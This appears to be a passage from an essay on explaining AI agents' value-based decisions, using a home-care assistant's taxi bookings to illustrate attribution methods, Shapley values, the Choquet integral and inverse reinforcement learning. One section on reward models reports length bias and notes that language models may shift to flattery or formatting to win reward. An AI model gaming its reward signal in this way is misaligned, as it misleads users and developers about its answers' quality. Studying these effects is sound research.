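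This is a smaller problem for the taxi than for moral theory. As Keeling acknowledges, the proof assumes that any other considerations in the case balance out, but the fare does not. In the earlier sum, safety and health were worth 5 points each, so either was enough to outweigh a fare of 4. If the fare rises to 8, only the two together outweigh it. The woman may therefore find that the same adding program books a taxi for either reason alone at one fare, but only for both together at a higher one.

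Brown defends addition by defining it more carefully. Suppose that the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values. Combining a fact with itself changes nothing, so its value would have to be twice itself, which is possible only if everything is worth zero. Brown traces this absurd result to counting the shared part of two facts twice. The corrected rule is:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

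The last term is the part of the combination that does not overlap with X. Kant's view of happiness fits this rule, although it conflicts with the simple version. But the parts being added are now facts such as "either she is not virtuous or she is happy", which nobody would give as a reason. Brown concludes that additivity, once corrected, places almost no limits on how people can rank complete situations of this kind. A list of contributions that adds up exactly to a program's score is therefore weak evidence that each value made a stable contribution of its own.

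Cullity (2018) takes an intermediate position in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, arguing that some considerations change direction with context while others do not. Hooker, another critic of Dancy, thinks the distinction between reasons and enablers is unnecessary. One could say that the assistant's reason was the woman's informed choice, instead of treating her knowledge as a separate enabler. The choice between these descriptions matters little for an explanation, as long as the assistant mentions that she knew.

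Designers can answer this question for their own programs before philosophers settle it for morality. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) describes opponents of moral principles as holding that no finite statement could capture when a feature gives rise to a reason or how reasons combine, and he argues that this leaves them with no coherent notion of a reason. A program with written values has finite code that determines both, so designers can check the code to see whether safety makes the same contribution every time. It does in the program that adds points for ice, but not in the one that multiplies by the fragility of her bones.

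When the values interact, there may be no answer to which of them deserves more credit for a single decision. Northcott reports in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that biologists widely accept that genes and environment are too entangled for either to get particular credit for one organism's trait. Across a population, however, one of them may be responsible for more of the variation. Similarly, the multiplying assistant's bookings for this woman vary over the winter with the ice, because her bones are equally fragile every day. Among all its clients on a single icy morning, the bookings vary with how fragile their bones are. "Mostly because of the ice" could therefore be the right explanation of why her bookings vary over the winter, but the wrong explanation of why bookings differ between clients that morning.

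### The value that lost

When values conflict, an explanation can easily name only the value that prevailed. CAVA's winning argument for turning on the sprinkler includes functioning but not conservation, the value sacrificed by turning it on. "For your safety" similarly leaves out the fare and the woman's wish to walk.

Naming only safety, the winning value, is accurate, but it suggests that the assistant would book the taxi at any fare. If safety counts 5 points in favor of the taxi and the fare counts 4 points against it, a modest fare increase will reverse the decision. The woman can't foresee this if she doesn't know that the assistant also weighed thrift.

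The losing value may also have shaped the decision. Suppose the assistant books the taxi only for the journey there, because the ice should melt by noon and she can then save a fare and have her walk. It chose a taxi for her safety, but made it one-way out of thrift and respect for her wishes. If its explanation credited only safety, she would not know why she has to walk home.

A person may also act later on a value they set aside today. Tzeng and Dignum describe a person who drives to work in severe weather instead of cycling, and plans to make up for it by skipping a car trip to a museum at the weekend. Someone who explained the drive by saying that the driver values comfort more than the environment would expect the driver to drive to the museum too. It would be more accurate to say that the driver postponed acting on the environmental value, but nobody could tell that from a record of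 one morning.

### Broad and narrow names for a value

An explanation can also go wrong because of how broadly it describes a value. McKinlay and colleagues give family loyalty as an example of a concern that could belong to more than one of Schwartz's values. It could fall under tradition or under security, which includes the safety of one's family. Suppose the assistant keeps the woman's Sundays free because her daughter visits then. "Out of family loyalty" is a fair description, but the broader value is tradition if the assistant protects Sundays because the family has always met on that day, and security if it does so to make sure somebody checks on her once a week.

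If the daughter starts to visit on Wednesdays instead, the first program will go on protecting Sundays, while the second will protect Wednesdays. "Family loyalty" is true of both but doesn't distinguish them. If the assistant replaces it with "tradition" or "security" to make the explanation sound more fundamental, a vague but true explanation may become false.

Tzeng and Dignum's example of a polluting factory has the opposite problem, because a single broad value supports two incompatible decisions. A planning program could approve or reject the factory "for the good of the community". That explanation may be sincere in both cases, but it doesn't show why the program chose one decision over the other. If the program approved the factory "for the jobs, despite the pollution", residents would know why and what they would have to dispute.

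A useful name is therefore narrow enough to distinguish the chosen option from the alternative, but broad enough to apply to the next decision. "To stop you slipping at the corner by the post office" is too narrow for the woman to learn much from. "For your safety" may be too broad, because she might expect the assistant to object when she lends a neighbour her door key. "To keep you from falling" is probably about right.

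### What the errors cost

The most obvious harm from crediting the wrong value is a wrong prediction, which may take a long time to appear. If the assistant books taxis for the sake of the woman's lungs, she will grow more confident in the explanation "for your safety" with every icy morning, until the first cold, dry day, when it books a taxi even though there is no ice. Values whose influence depends on context make this problem worse. According to a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, it is easier to predict what follows from principles than from reasons that can count for an action, against it or not at all.

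People also use explanations to decide what to change. As with the taxi contract, turning down the weight on safety won't stop the taxis if health is enough by itself. A wrong correction is more dangerous with the program that multiplies. If the daughter halves the weight on health because she thinks the assistant fusses over her mother's health, she also halves the score for fragile bones on ice, from 9 to 4.5. That is less than the fare, so her mother walks on the ice. If the explanation had named the combination, the daughter would have known that she couldn't adjust the two weights independently.

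Finally, a wrong explanation can miss the woman's actual objection or lead her to fix something that won't change the decision. She may already know about the ice and object only to the fare, or to a program changing her plans. Telling her again how slippery the pavement is would only repeat what she already accepts. Or she may believe the explanation and buy ice grips for her boots. The grips make her safe on the pavement, but the taxi still comes the next morning because the air is too cold for her lungs. If the assistant had mentioned her lungs as well, she could also have bought a scarf.

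## Calculating how much each value contributed

The daughter who halved the weight on health needed to know how much health had contributed to the booking. That is hard to say for an assistant that multiplies its ratings. For one that adds up weighted payoffs, it is easy, because only the differences between the options matter. If wᵢ is the weight of value i and rᵢ an option's payoff on it, the value contributes this much to choosing the taxi over the walk:

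wᵢ × (rᵢ(taxi) − rᵢ(walk))

Suppose that payoffs run from 0 to 10 and the assistant has these settings:

| Value | Weight | Payoff of the taxi | Payoff of the walk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 9 | 3 | +3 |
| Health | 0.2 | 6 | 5 | +0.2 |
| Thrift | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | −2.4 |

The taxi wins by 0.8 points. Without safety, the walk would win by 2.2, but without health, the taxi would still win by 0.6. "For your safety, although it costs you the fare" is therefore a fair summary. Contributions are also safer to report than weights, because weights depend on the units. If the designer scored thrift from 0 to 100 instead, its weight relative to the others would have to be ten times smaller to keep the same choices, but its contribution would stay the same.

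The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 when a sum can represent a person's preferences. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later made his condition, called mutual preferential independence, standard in decision analysis. It requires that the person's preferences about any group of attributes not depend on the levels of the remaining attributes. Under this condition, a sum can represent the preferences if at least three attributes matter and small changes in them never make preferences jump. With only two attributes, the theorem requires a further condition.

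The assistant that multiplies fails this test, because whether it pays the fare to avoid ice depends on a third attribute, the strength of the client's bones. The test concerns preferences, not which attributes occur together, so an assistant can pass it even if ice and cold air occur together every morning.

### Splitting the reward of a learning agent

Many agents learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and adjust to the rewards that follow. Such an agent often estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward it expects after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The Q-value doesn't show where the reward will come from. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed splitting the reward into meaningful types and learning a separate Q-value for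 each:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and c is a type of reward. Subtracting one action's Q-values from another's, type by type, explains why the agent prefers one of them. In a simulated moon landing, the types include a penalty for the fuel burned by each kind of engine, a penalty for crashing and a bonus for landing safely.

The list of differences can get long, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. A program adds up all the disadvantages of the chosen action, then collects its advantages, starting with the largest, until they outweigh that total. To find the disadvantages that made all those advantages necessary, it leaves out the smallest advantage it collected and looks for the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds the remaining advantages. For the assistant in the table, safety alone (3) outweighs thrift (2.4), so the explanation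 contains safety in favour and thrift against.

The method does worse with the earlier assistant that gave the taxi 5 points for safety, 5 for health and −4 for the fare. Either advantage alone outweighs the fare, so the explanation includes only one of them, and the woman doesn't learn that there was a second sufficient reason. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties alphabetically, so she would hear "for your health". If safety were worth 5.1 points, she would hear "for your safety" instead.

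A more serious error can arise while the agent is learning. A method called HRA trains each component as if that component alone would choose all later actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world containing cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. On the square below a treasure, the HRA agent moved into a wall and stayed there until the episode ended. Its gold component predicted a reward for every move that did not end the episode, because an agent seeking only gold could still have collected some later. An explanation built from the components would therefore have given gold credit for the move into the wall, even though the agent never went to collect any.

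Their own method finds the action with the highest total, then updates every component assuming that the agent will take that action. They prove that the components converge to the correct values if the agent stores its estimates in a table. But even a correct component depends on all of the agent's values. The safety component is the safety the agent can expect given everything its other values will lead it to do later. If the agent will walk home to save money, the safety credited to this morning's taxi already takes that walk into account.

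Reward types can be human values, though they don't have to be. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives each value, such as fairness, its own reward function and combines these functions into one for the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several works that combine reward decomposition with other techniques. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a 2019 user study found that decomposition helped people understand an agent's behaviour.

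In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a language model to read the code of the reward function, identify the meaningful components and rewrite the code to return each one separately. The system then shows how much of each component the agent expects and when. They tested it on an agent that controls water levels in four connected tanks. The system matched users' questions to the right explanation tool 96.7% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct. The language model also names the components, so the system could calculate a penalty for abrupt pumping correctly but label it "safety" when the engineer had added it to save energy.

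In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) examine which behaviours serve which objective. They record an agent's movements, group similar stretches into clusters, and train new agents on the recordings with one cluster missing. If removing long leaps makes a simulated robot slower but saves energy, then leaping served speed at the expense of energy. Their score gives most credit to clusters whose removal moves the objectives in opposite directions, since a drop in everything may only mean that the remaining data were poor. But they remove only one cluster at a time. If a robot had two gaits that saved energy equally well, removing either might change little, and both would seem unimportant. The same can happen with two values that support the same decision.

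### The same taxi from two different programs

Two versions of the home-care assistant both rate the taxi at 6 for safety and 6 for health, and they differ only in how they combine the ratings. The overlap program uses the higher rating because both ratings concern the same broken hip, which it should count only once. The joint program uses the lower rating because it treats a fall as worth paying to prevent only if the ice makes one likely and her bones make it harmful. A value that isn't counted gets a rating of 0. Each program then subtracts 2 for the fare.

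Let v(S) be the taxi's margin over walking when only the values in the set S count. If none count, the margin is 0.

| Values that count | Overlap program | Joint program |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6 | 0 |
| Health | 6 | 0 |
| Thrift | −2 | −2 |
| Safety and health | 6 | 6 |
| Safety and thrift | 4 | −2 |
| Health and thrift | 4 | −2 |
| All three | 4 | 4 |

Both programs book the taxi with a margin of 4, and thrift contributes −2 in every combination. The difficulty is how to divide the other 6 points between safety and health.

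A tester could remove one value and see how far the margin falls. In the overlap program, removing either safety or health changes nothing, so each gets 0. In the joint program, removing either one lowers the margin by 6 points, so each gets 6. If the tester instead counts each value alone, each gets 6 in the overlap program and 0 in the joint program. With thrift included, the contributions add up to −2 or 10, not the actual margin of 4. If the programs used a plain weighted sum, both methods would give the same answer.

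A third method adds the values one at a time and credits each with the change it makes. The credits always add up to the whole margin, but each value's credit depends on the order in which the values are added. If safety is added first, it gets 6 points and health gets 0 in the overlap program, while safety gets 0 and health gets 6 in the joint program.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. A value's Shapley share is its average contribution over all n! orders in which one could add the n values:

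φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(values before i, together with i) − v(values before i)]

Three values can be added in six orders. Safety comes before health in three of them and after it in the other three. In the overlap program, safety adds 6 points when it comes before health and nothing when it comes after, so its share, the average over the six orders, is 3. In the joint program, safety adds 6 points only when it comes after health, so its share is also 3.

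| Method | Overlap program: safety, health | Joint program: safety, health |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one value | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| Count one value alone | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Add safety first | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| Shapley share | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, explain that the method is attractive because it is the only way of dividing the whole total that meets three requirements. Players who always add the same amount get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's shares in two games add up to that player's share in the combined game. They quote game theorists who find the last requirement "mathematically convenient" but much less innocuous than the others.

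Equal shares seem fair here because safety and health are interchangeable in each program. But the woman would be wrong to use these shares for predictions. If she subtracts the 2 points for thrift from the 3 for safety, she will conclude that safety alone would have justified the taxi, which is true only of the overlap program. If thrift were worth 4 points, she would conclude that safety alone would not have justified the taxi, which is true only of the joint program.

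Averaging over orders is also a mistake if the program itself considers the values in a particular order. An assistant that checks safety first, and stops once it has found a sufficient reason, has the same figures as the overlap program. Its Shapley shares are therefore 3 for safety and 3 for health, although health played no part in this morning's booking. Adding safety first gives 6 for safety and 0 for health, which is correct for that program.

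Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders that put causes before their effects. This raises a problem when safety is a means to health. Preventing the fall is the cause and the unbroken hip is the effect, so safety would come first and get all 6 points in the overlap program. Someone who thinks only ultimate reasons deserve credit would give all 6 to health.

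### Measuring interaction

Another number distinguishes the two programs. The interaction index of safety and health compares what they contribute together with the sum of what they contribute separately:

I = v(safety and health) − v(safety) − v(health) + v(neither)

This difference is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6 in the overlap program and 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 in the joint program. With more values, the index is an average of this difference over the sets of other values that might also count. Including thrift changes nothing here, because it takes 2 points from every term and the subtractions cancel.

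Together, the shares and the index recover the information that the shares alone lose. In these two programs, a value's effect when it counts alone is its share minus half the index, and its effect when it is added last is its share plus half the index. For the overlap program, the effect is 3 − (−3) = 6 alone and 3 + (−3) = 0 when added last. For the joint program, the effect is 0 alone and 6 when added last.

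From these figures, an assistant could work out whether either value alone outweighed the fare or only the two together did. It could not work this out from just the sign of the index. The assistant with 5 points for safety, 5 for health and −4 for the fare has an index of 0, even though either value was enough to justify the taxi.

### The Choquet integral

The two programs are extreme cases of a formula called the Choquet integral, which decision analysts use when criteria interact. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) describes it as a generalisation of the weighted sum. A weighted sum has one weight for each criterion, while the Choquet integral has one for each set of criteria. *Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral* (2017) gives a convenient form of it, which for safety and health comes to:

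C = m₁ × safety + m₂ × health + m₁₂ × (the lower of the two ratings)

The first two coefficients apply to the values separately and the third to the pair. They add up to 1. If m₁₂ is negative, the formula takes away part of what the values have in common, and if it is positive, the formula rewards an option for doing well on both. Suppose that the taxi is rated 6 for safety but only 2 for health:

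| Model | m₁ | m₂ | m₁₂ | Score of the taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 1 | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Partial overlap | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 4.8 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Fully joint | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the fully joint model, each value has a veto, because a high rating for safety can't make up for a low rating for health, or vice versa. In models that include interactions only between pairs of values, the interaction index is m₁₂. This index is −1 in the full-overlap model and 1 in the fully joint model. When both ratings are 6, multiplying the indices by 6 gives the −6 and 6 calculated above.

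A 6 for safety must mean as much as a 6 for health, because the formula depends on which of the two ratings is lower. Adding a criterion to a set must never reduce the set's weight, so a fare worth −2 cannot enter the formula directly. The designer can subtract the fare afterwards, as the two programs do, or rate both options on thrift from 0 upwards.

The number of settings also grows quickly, because a model with n criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 of them, or 1,022 for Schwartz's ten values. Analysts usually keep only single criteria and pairs, which leaves a manageable 55 coefficients. The reduced model cannot represent an assistant that books a taxi only when three values all favour it.

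Shapley's method has a second use in this model, which is easy to confuse with the first. *An outranking Choquet integral formulation for multi-criteria sorting problems with heterogeneous scales* (2019) uses a Shapley index to measure a criterion's average importance in the model, which is the same for every decision. In the full-overlap model, safety has an index of 0.5, even on a dry day in June when the taxi and the walk are equally safe and safety contributes nothing to the choice.

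### Turning the numbers into an explanation

Christophe Labreuche, a researcher at the electronics company Thales, has spent years studying how to explain such models to people. He objected that earlier systems selected arguments for their explanations without any formal justification, and his *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model* provides one for models that assign weights to attributes. A later paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations of Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models* (2023), covers both the weighted sum, which assumes that the criteria are independent, and a Choquet model in which they interact.

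Saying whether each value is necessary or sufficient describes the taxi decision better than giving each value a single share. In the overlap program, either safety or health is sufficient to outweigh the fare, so neither is necessary. In the joint program, both are necessary, and they are sufficient only together. From this, the daughter could tell what would happen if she switched off either value.

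Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) avoid numbers by explaining a preference as a sequence of swaps, each simple enough for the user to check. The assistant might remind the woman that she would pay £10 to avoid an icy walk, and then point out that the taxi costs £7. She can reject either step without knowing anything about weights. Belahcene and colleagues show that there is no general limit on how many swaps an explanation may need, but that there is a limit when each criterion has only two reference levels.

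Practical models often arrange criteria in a tree, as Osman and d'Inverno do with values. In *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, Labreuche and Fossier define an index of each attribute's influence for such trees and prove that it is the only one that meets their requirements. The tree matters because ordinary Shapley shares depend on how finely the designer divides the values.

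Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has two features and then gains an exact copy of one of them. The predictions stay the same, but the shares change. The same thing happens if the designer of the taxi program lists "wellbeing" as a separate value that always has the same rating as health:

| | Safety | Health | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap program, two values | 3 | 3 | – |
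| Overlap program, three values | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Joint program, two values | 3 | 3 | – |
| Joint program, three values | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the overlap program, the new name raises the combined share of health and wellbeing from 3 to 4. In the joint program, where safety now needs only one of them, the new name lowers their combined share from 3 to 2. Both programs still book the same taxis as before. A designer could avoid these changes in credit by putting health and wellbeing on one branch of a tree, dividing the credit between the branches first, and then dividing it within each branch. Safety would keep its 3 points in both programs.

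Since Schwartz considers values a continuum that researchers can divide in different places, this problem can affect any list of values. A company that wanted its assistant to appear caring could raise the total credit for health in an overlap program by splitting health into five values.

### Do the objections to feature attribution apply to values?

Most critics of Shapley shares are writing about input features, such as the temperature or the woman's age. Some of their objections are weaker for values that a designer has written down.

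To calculate a feature's share, a tester has to find out what the model would do without it, but a model that uses temperature needs a temperature every time it runs. Kumar and colleagues describe two ways to replace the missing feature. The tester can estimate what it would probably be, given the others, which requires a lot of extra modelling. Or the tester can draw it independently of some of the others, which may produce impossible combinations that were not in the model's training data. A written value is easier to remove, because the tester can set its weight to 0 and run the program again.

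Even so, removing a value requires care. If the weights have to add up to 1, as in the scheme by Tzeng and colleagues, removing safety from the first assistant in this section raises the weight of health from 0.2 to 0.4 and that of thrift from 0.3 to 0.6. The walk then wins by 4.4 points instead of 2.2, so thrift looks twice as influential as it was. Removing a value is harder still when an agent has learned from rewards. Without the reward for safety, the agent would have learned different behaviour, so the tester would have to train it again.

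Kumar and colleagues also point out that shares of a prediction usually explain why it differs from the average prediction, which may not be what anyone expected or asked about. In the taxi example, the shares instead explain the margin over walking, which the woman had planned to do.

Other objections apply in full. One is that when a result needs every feature, Shapley shares are equal, whatever the size of the individual contributions. If a program multiplies a safety rating of 9 for the ice by a health rating of 1 for her bones, safety and health get 4.5 points each, the same as if both ratings had been 3.

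Kumar and colleagues also discuss the example of a beetle species that grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Someone who asks why one beetle has longer wings than another with the same mutations wants to hear about the temperature, which was necessary, and not about either mutation, since the other could have replaced it. Dividing the credit among all three doesn't single out the temperature. The same objection applies if the assistant that has only a thermometer divides the credit for a taxi between safety and health.

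A consideration can have a share of 0 and still matter. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves this for features, and Horty's runner shows how it can happen with reasons. Suppose heat alone counts 6 points against a run and rain alone counts 4, but the two together count only 2 because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Rain adds 4 points when counted first and removes 4 when counted after heat, so its average contribution, which is its share, is 0. But on a hot day, rain reduces the case against running from 6 points to 2.

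Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods, such as SHAP, whose credits add up to the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and which treat features separately when the model does. They ask whether a user can tell from the credits how the model will respond to a small change in one feature, for instance whether a loan applicant should raise or lower it.

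In the worst case, the user can do no better than guess. For any behaviour near the applicant's present position and any amount of credit for the feature, there is a model that has both, because its behaviour further away can make up the difference. The credit reflects the whole range between the baseline and the applicant, but the applicant cares only about the next step. In experiments with ten neural networks trained on each of eight datasets, SHAP did little better than chance at this kind of question.

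The theorem applies only when the features can take more than a few different levels and the models are flexible enough for their outputs to curve between the baseline and the case in question. It does not cover linear models. It also does not cover a table of three values that are each either on or off, where the tester can read the effect of removing safety directly from the rows.

But the daughter is more likely to turn a weight down than to switch it off. If halving the weight on safety halves its rating to 3, the overlap program still gives the taxi 6 points before the fare, because it uses the rating for health, while the joint program gives it 3. She couldn't predict either result from equal shares of 3 and 3. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. The daughter could do this by trying the new setting on last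 winter's mornings before she saves it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features vary together, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on the same features to different degrees. This matters less for a single program whose weights are written down, since there is only one model to be faithful to, and more if somebody has to estimate the weights from behaviour.

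### Length and helpfulness in reward models

Objectives that vary together cause measurable problems in language model training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The score is a single number meant to reflect helpfulness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a length bias, in which long answers get high scores regardless of how helpful they are. A high score may therefore reflect length, which isn't a value, rather than helpfulness.

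*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how closely three reward models' scores follow answer length on the RewardBench 2 test set. It uses a rank correlation, which is 0 if score and length are unrelated and 1 if the longer answer always scores higher.

| Reward model | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 |

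The researchers say that the Skywork models had training meant to remove length bias, yet a correlation of nearly 0.3 remains. This could mean that the training failed or that the longer answers in this test really are better. When the researchers applied a length correction to the AllenAI model, on data unlike the data they had developed the correction on, the correlation rose to 0.441.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, its failure rate more than doubled. Length was partly a sign of quality, so some of the credit that seemed to belong to length belonged to helpfulness.

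*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for one such feature shifts training pressure to others. This can happen because reward models rely on several features that vary together, each of which is some evidence of quality. Similarly, in the overlap program, when the daughter switches off safety, the taxis keep coming because of health. A developer who sees answers getting shorter may conclude that the model now prioritizes helpfulness, when it has only shifted to using flattery or bold type.

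Replacing the single score with a list of separate criteria does not necessarily help. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites work on training with checklists, where criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers met more of these criteria, while criteria that require something to be absent showed no such pattern. Most of the credit could therefore still go to length, even if each criterion names a sensible aim.

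The contributions of some objectives can be separated cleanly. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) calculates how much a developer loses by treating the parts of a combined reward independently, and finds that the loss is small if the parts hardly vary together. Its example is a model rewarded for correct formatting and for accuracy. A well-formatted answer can be right or wrong, so the two rewards are nearly unrelated and adding them works well. Before trusting the shares, a developer can measure how the rewards vary together across a sample of answers.

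## Inferring values from choices and stated motives

A developer can set the weights the assistant gives to different values and look them up later, but nobody has written down the woman's weights. If the assistant is supposed to weigh safety and health as she does, it has to infer her weights from what she does and says. Her daughter has to do the same to explain her mother's choices.

Suppose that the assistant only watches for the first month. The city pays for taxis, so thrift has no bearing, and the woman always picks the option with the higher weighted sum. Let w be the weight she gives safety and 1 − w the weight she gives health. The assistant records how much better each option she chose was than the one she rejected:

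| Choice | Safety | Health |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi over a walk on ice | +6 | +3 |
| A taxi over a walk in sleet | +4 | +1 |
| Staying in over going out in a storm | +5 | +5 |

On the icy morning, the taxi wins by 6w + 3(1 − w), which is positive for every w from 0 to 1. The other two recorded choices also beat their alternatives whatever w is. Somebody who cared only about safety would have made the same choices as somebody who cared only about health, so every split of the weight fits the record equally well, and a hundred more icy mornings wouldn't change that.

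Only a choice in which the two values favour different options can show which one matters more to her. On a mild morning, when leaves make the pavement slightly slippery, the taxi is 1 point better for safety, but the walk is 3 points better for health. She takes the taxi if w is above 0.75 and walks if it is below. After heavy rain, the taxi is 3 points better for safety and the walk is 3 points better for health, so the threshold is 0.5. If she walks on the mild morning and takes the taxi after the rain, w is between 0.5 and 0.75. Before those two mornings, the assistant could have predicted every choice she made without having grounds to say that she took taxis mainly for her safety.

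### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a general version of this exercise, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, if the woman could walk, take a taxi or stay in, and always takes the taxi, any reward that ranks the taxi first fits. Her behaviour doesn't show which of the other two she likes better. A reward of zero for every option also fits, because it makes all three equally good.

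Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculate what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. The answer depends on the kind of data:

| What the observer knows | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | How much worse the other actions are, among much else |
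| How often a chooser who makes mistakes takes each action | Rewards that cancel out over time, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action |
| An error-free ranking of all possible stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards |
| How often a chooser who makes mistakes prefers one stretch to another, for all possible pairs | Only the rewards for impossible events |

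If the woman gains points on entering a situation and loses them on leaving it, the points cancel out over time. Adding them to a reward R₁ gives R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the situation she leaves, s′ is the one she enters, Φ assigns any number to each situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. An observer could therefore credit her with any amount of pleasure at reaching the library steps, as long as it is matched by equal displeasure at leaving them.

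Surprisingly, a chooser who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Skalse and colleagues use a common model in which mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. If G is the total reward of an option and β measures how reliably the person chooses, then:

P(taxi) = exp(βG(taxi)) / [exp(βG(taxi)) + exp(βG(walk))]

During the month of observation, a woman who cared only about safety would have made the fewest mistakes on ice, where safety favoured her choice by 6 points. One who cared only about health would have made the fewest in storms. An observer could therefore infer which value she cares about from her mistakes, though not from her usual choices. This works only if her mistakes follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data.

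They also point out that ambiguity is often harmless. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in some application, there is no need to identify the true one. An assistant that only has to book the taxis she would have chosen can use almost any of these kinds of data, as long as circumstances stay the same. Explaining her choices is more demanding, because identical bookings can have different explanations.

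Even predictions of her bookings can be wrong if circumstances change. Suppose a walk on ice ends in a fall one time in ten, and her behaviour shows that such a walk is worth 0 to her on average. She may value an uneventful walk at 2 points and a fall at −18, or she may value both at 0. If ice grips halve the risk of falling, the walk is worth 1 point in the first case and still 0 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the chances of different outcomes change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give any answer. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action, as they do here.

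Combining sources whose gaps differ is a partial remedy, since together they leave less undetermined than either does alone. Most sources from a single environment have similar gaps, so Skalse and colleagues suggest observing people in several. The mild morning and the rainy one helped in the same way, by changing what each option offered.

### Choosers who may be irrational

These results assume that the observer knows how the woman turns her preferences into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which converts the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

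Any reward then fits any behaviour. To prove it, one can simply pick a reward and pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The woman's taxis on icy mornings fit all of these descriptions:

- She wants to avoid falling and plans well.
- She wants to fall, but always picks the option that is worst by her own standards.
- She doesn't want anything, and takes taxis on icy mornings out of habit.

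Preferring the simplest description doesn't rule out the last two, even though they seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by that measure both are fairly simple. The second description reverses both the goal and the planning of the first, which takes only a few extra instructions. The third needs little more than a list of what she does.

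A realistic description is likely to be longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An assistant that assumed those prices reflected only people's values would mistake the effect of an irrelevant number for thrift. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic descriptions are longer, and their results on simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term that has no generally accepted definition.

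More observation may not solve this problem, although it can remove much of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described if the chooser is fully rational and is watched in enough different environments. The woman's choice on the mild morning separates safety from health only if she takes the option she prefers. If she walked because she forgot that she could call a taxi, we can infer little about w from her choice.

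To infer people's values from their choices, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they can't be inferred from behaviour alone. People share many of them, which is why a neighbour who sees a woman fall doesn't conclude that she enjoys falling. The problem is smaller when the values being inferred are an AI assistant's, because a designer can check its code.

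### Value inference in three steps

We can't inspect a person's values directly, but we can observe their choices and ask about their motives. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio et al., 2023) combines both kinds of evidence. It divides value inference into identifying the relevant values, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating the results over a group. Each step can introduce its own error into an explanation.

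The first step is to identify the relevant values. Like Tzeng and Dignum, Liscio and colleagues consider general lists of human values too generic for most practical uses. An explanation can't credit a value that is missing from the list. If an assistant's list contains safety, health and thrift but not independence, the assistant will have to explain the woman's walks by health or thrift, even if she walks because she likes to manage on her own.

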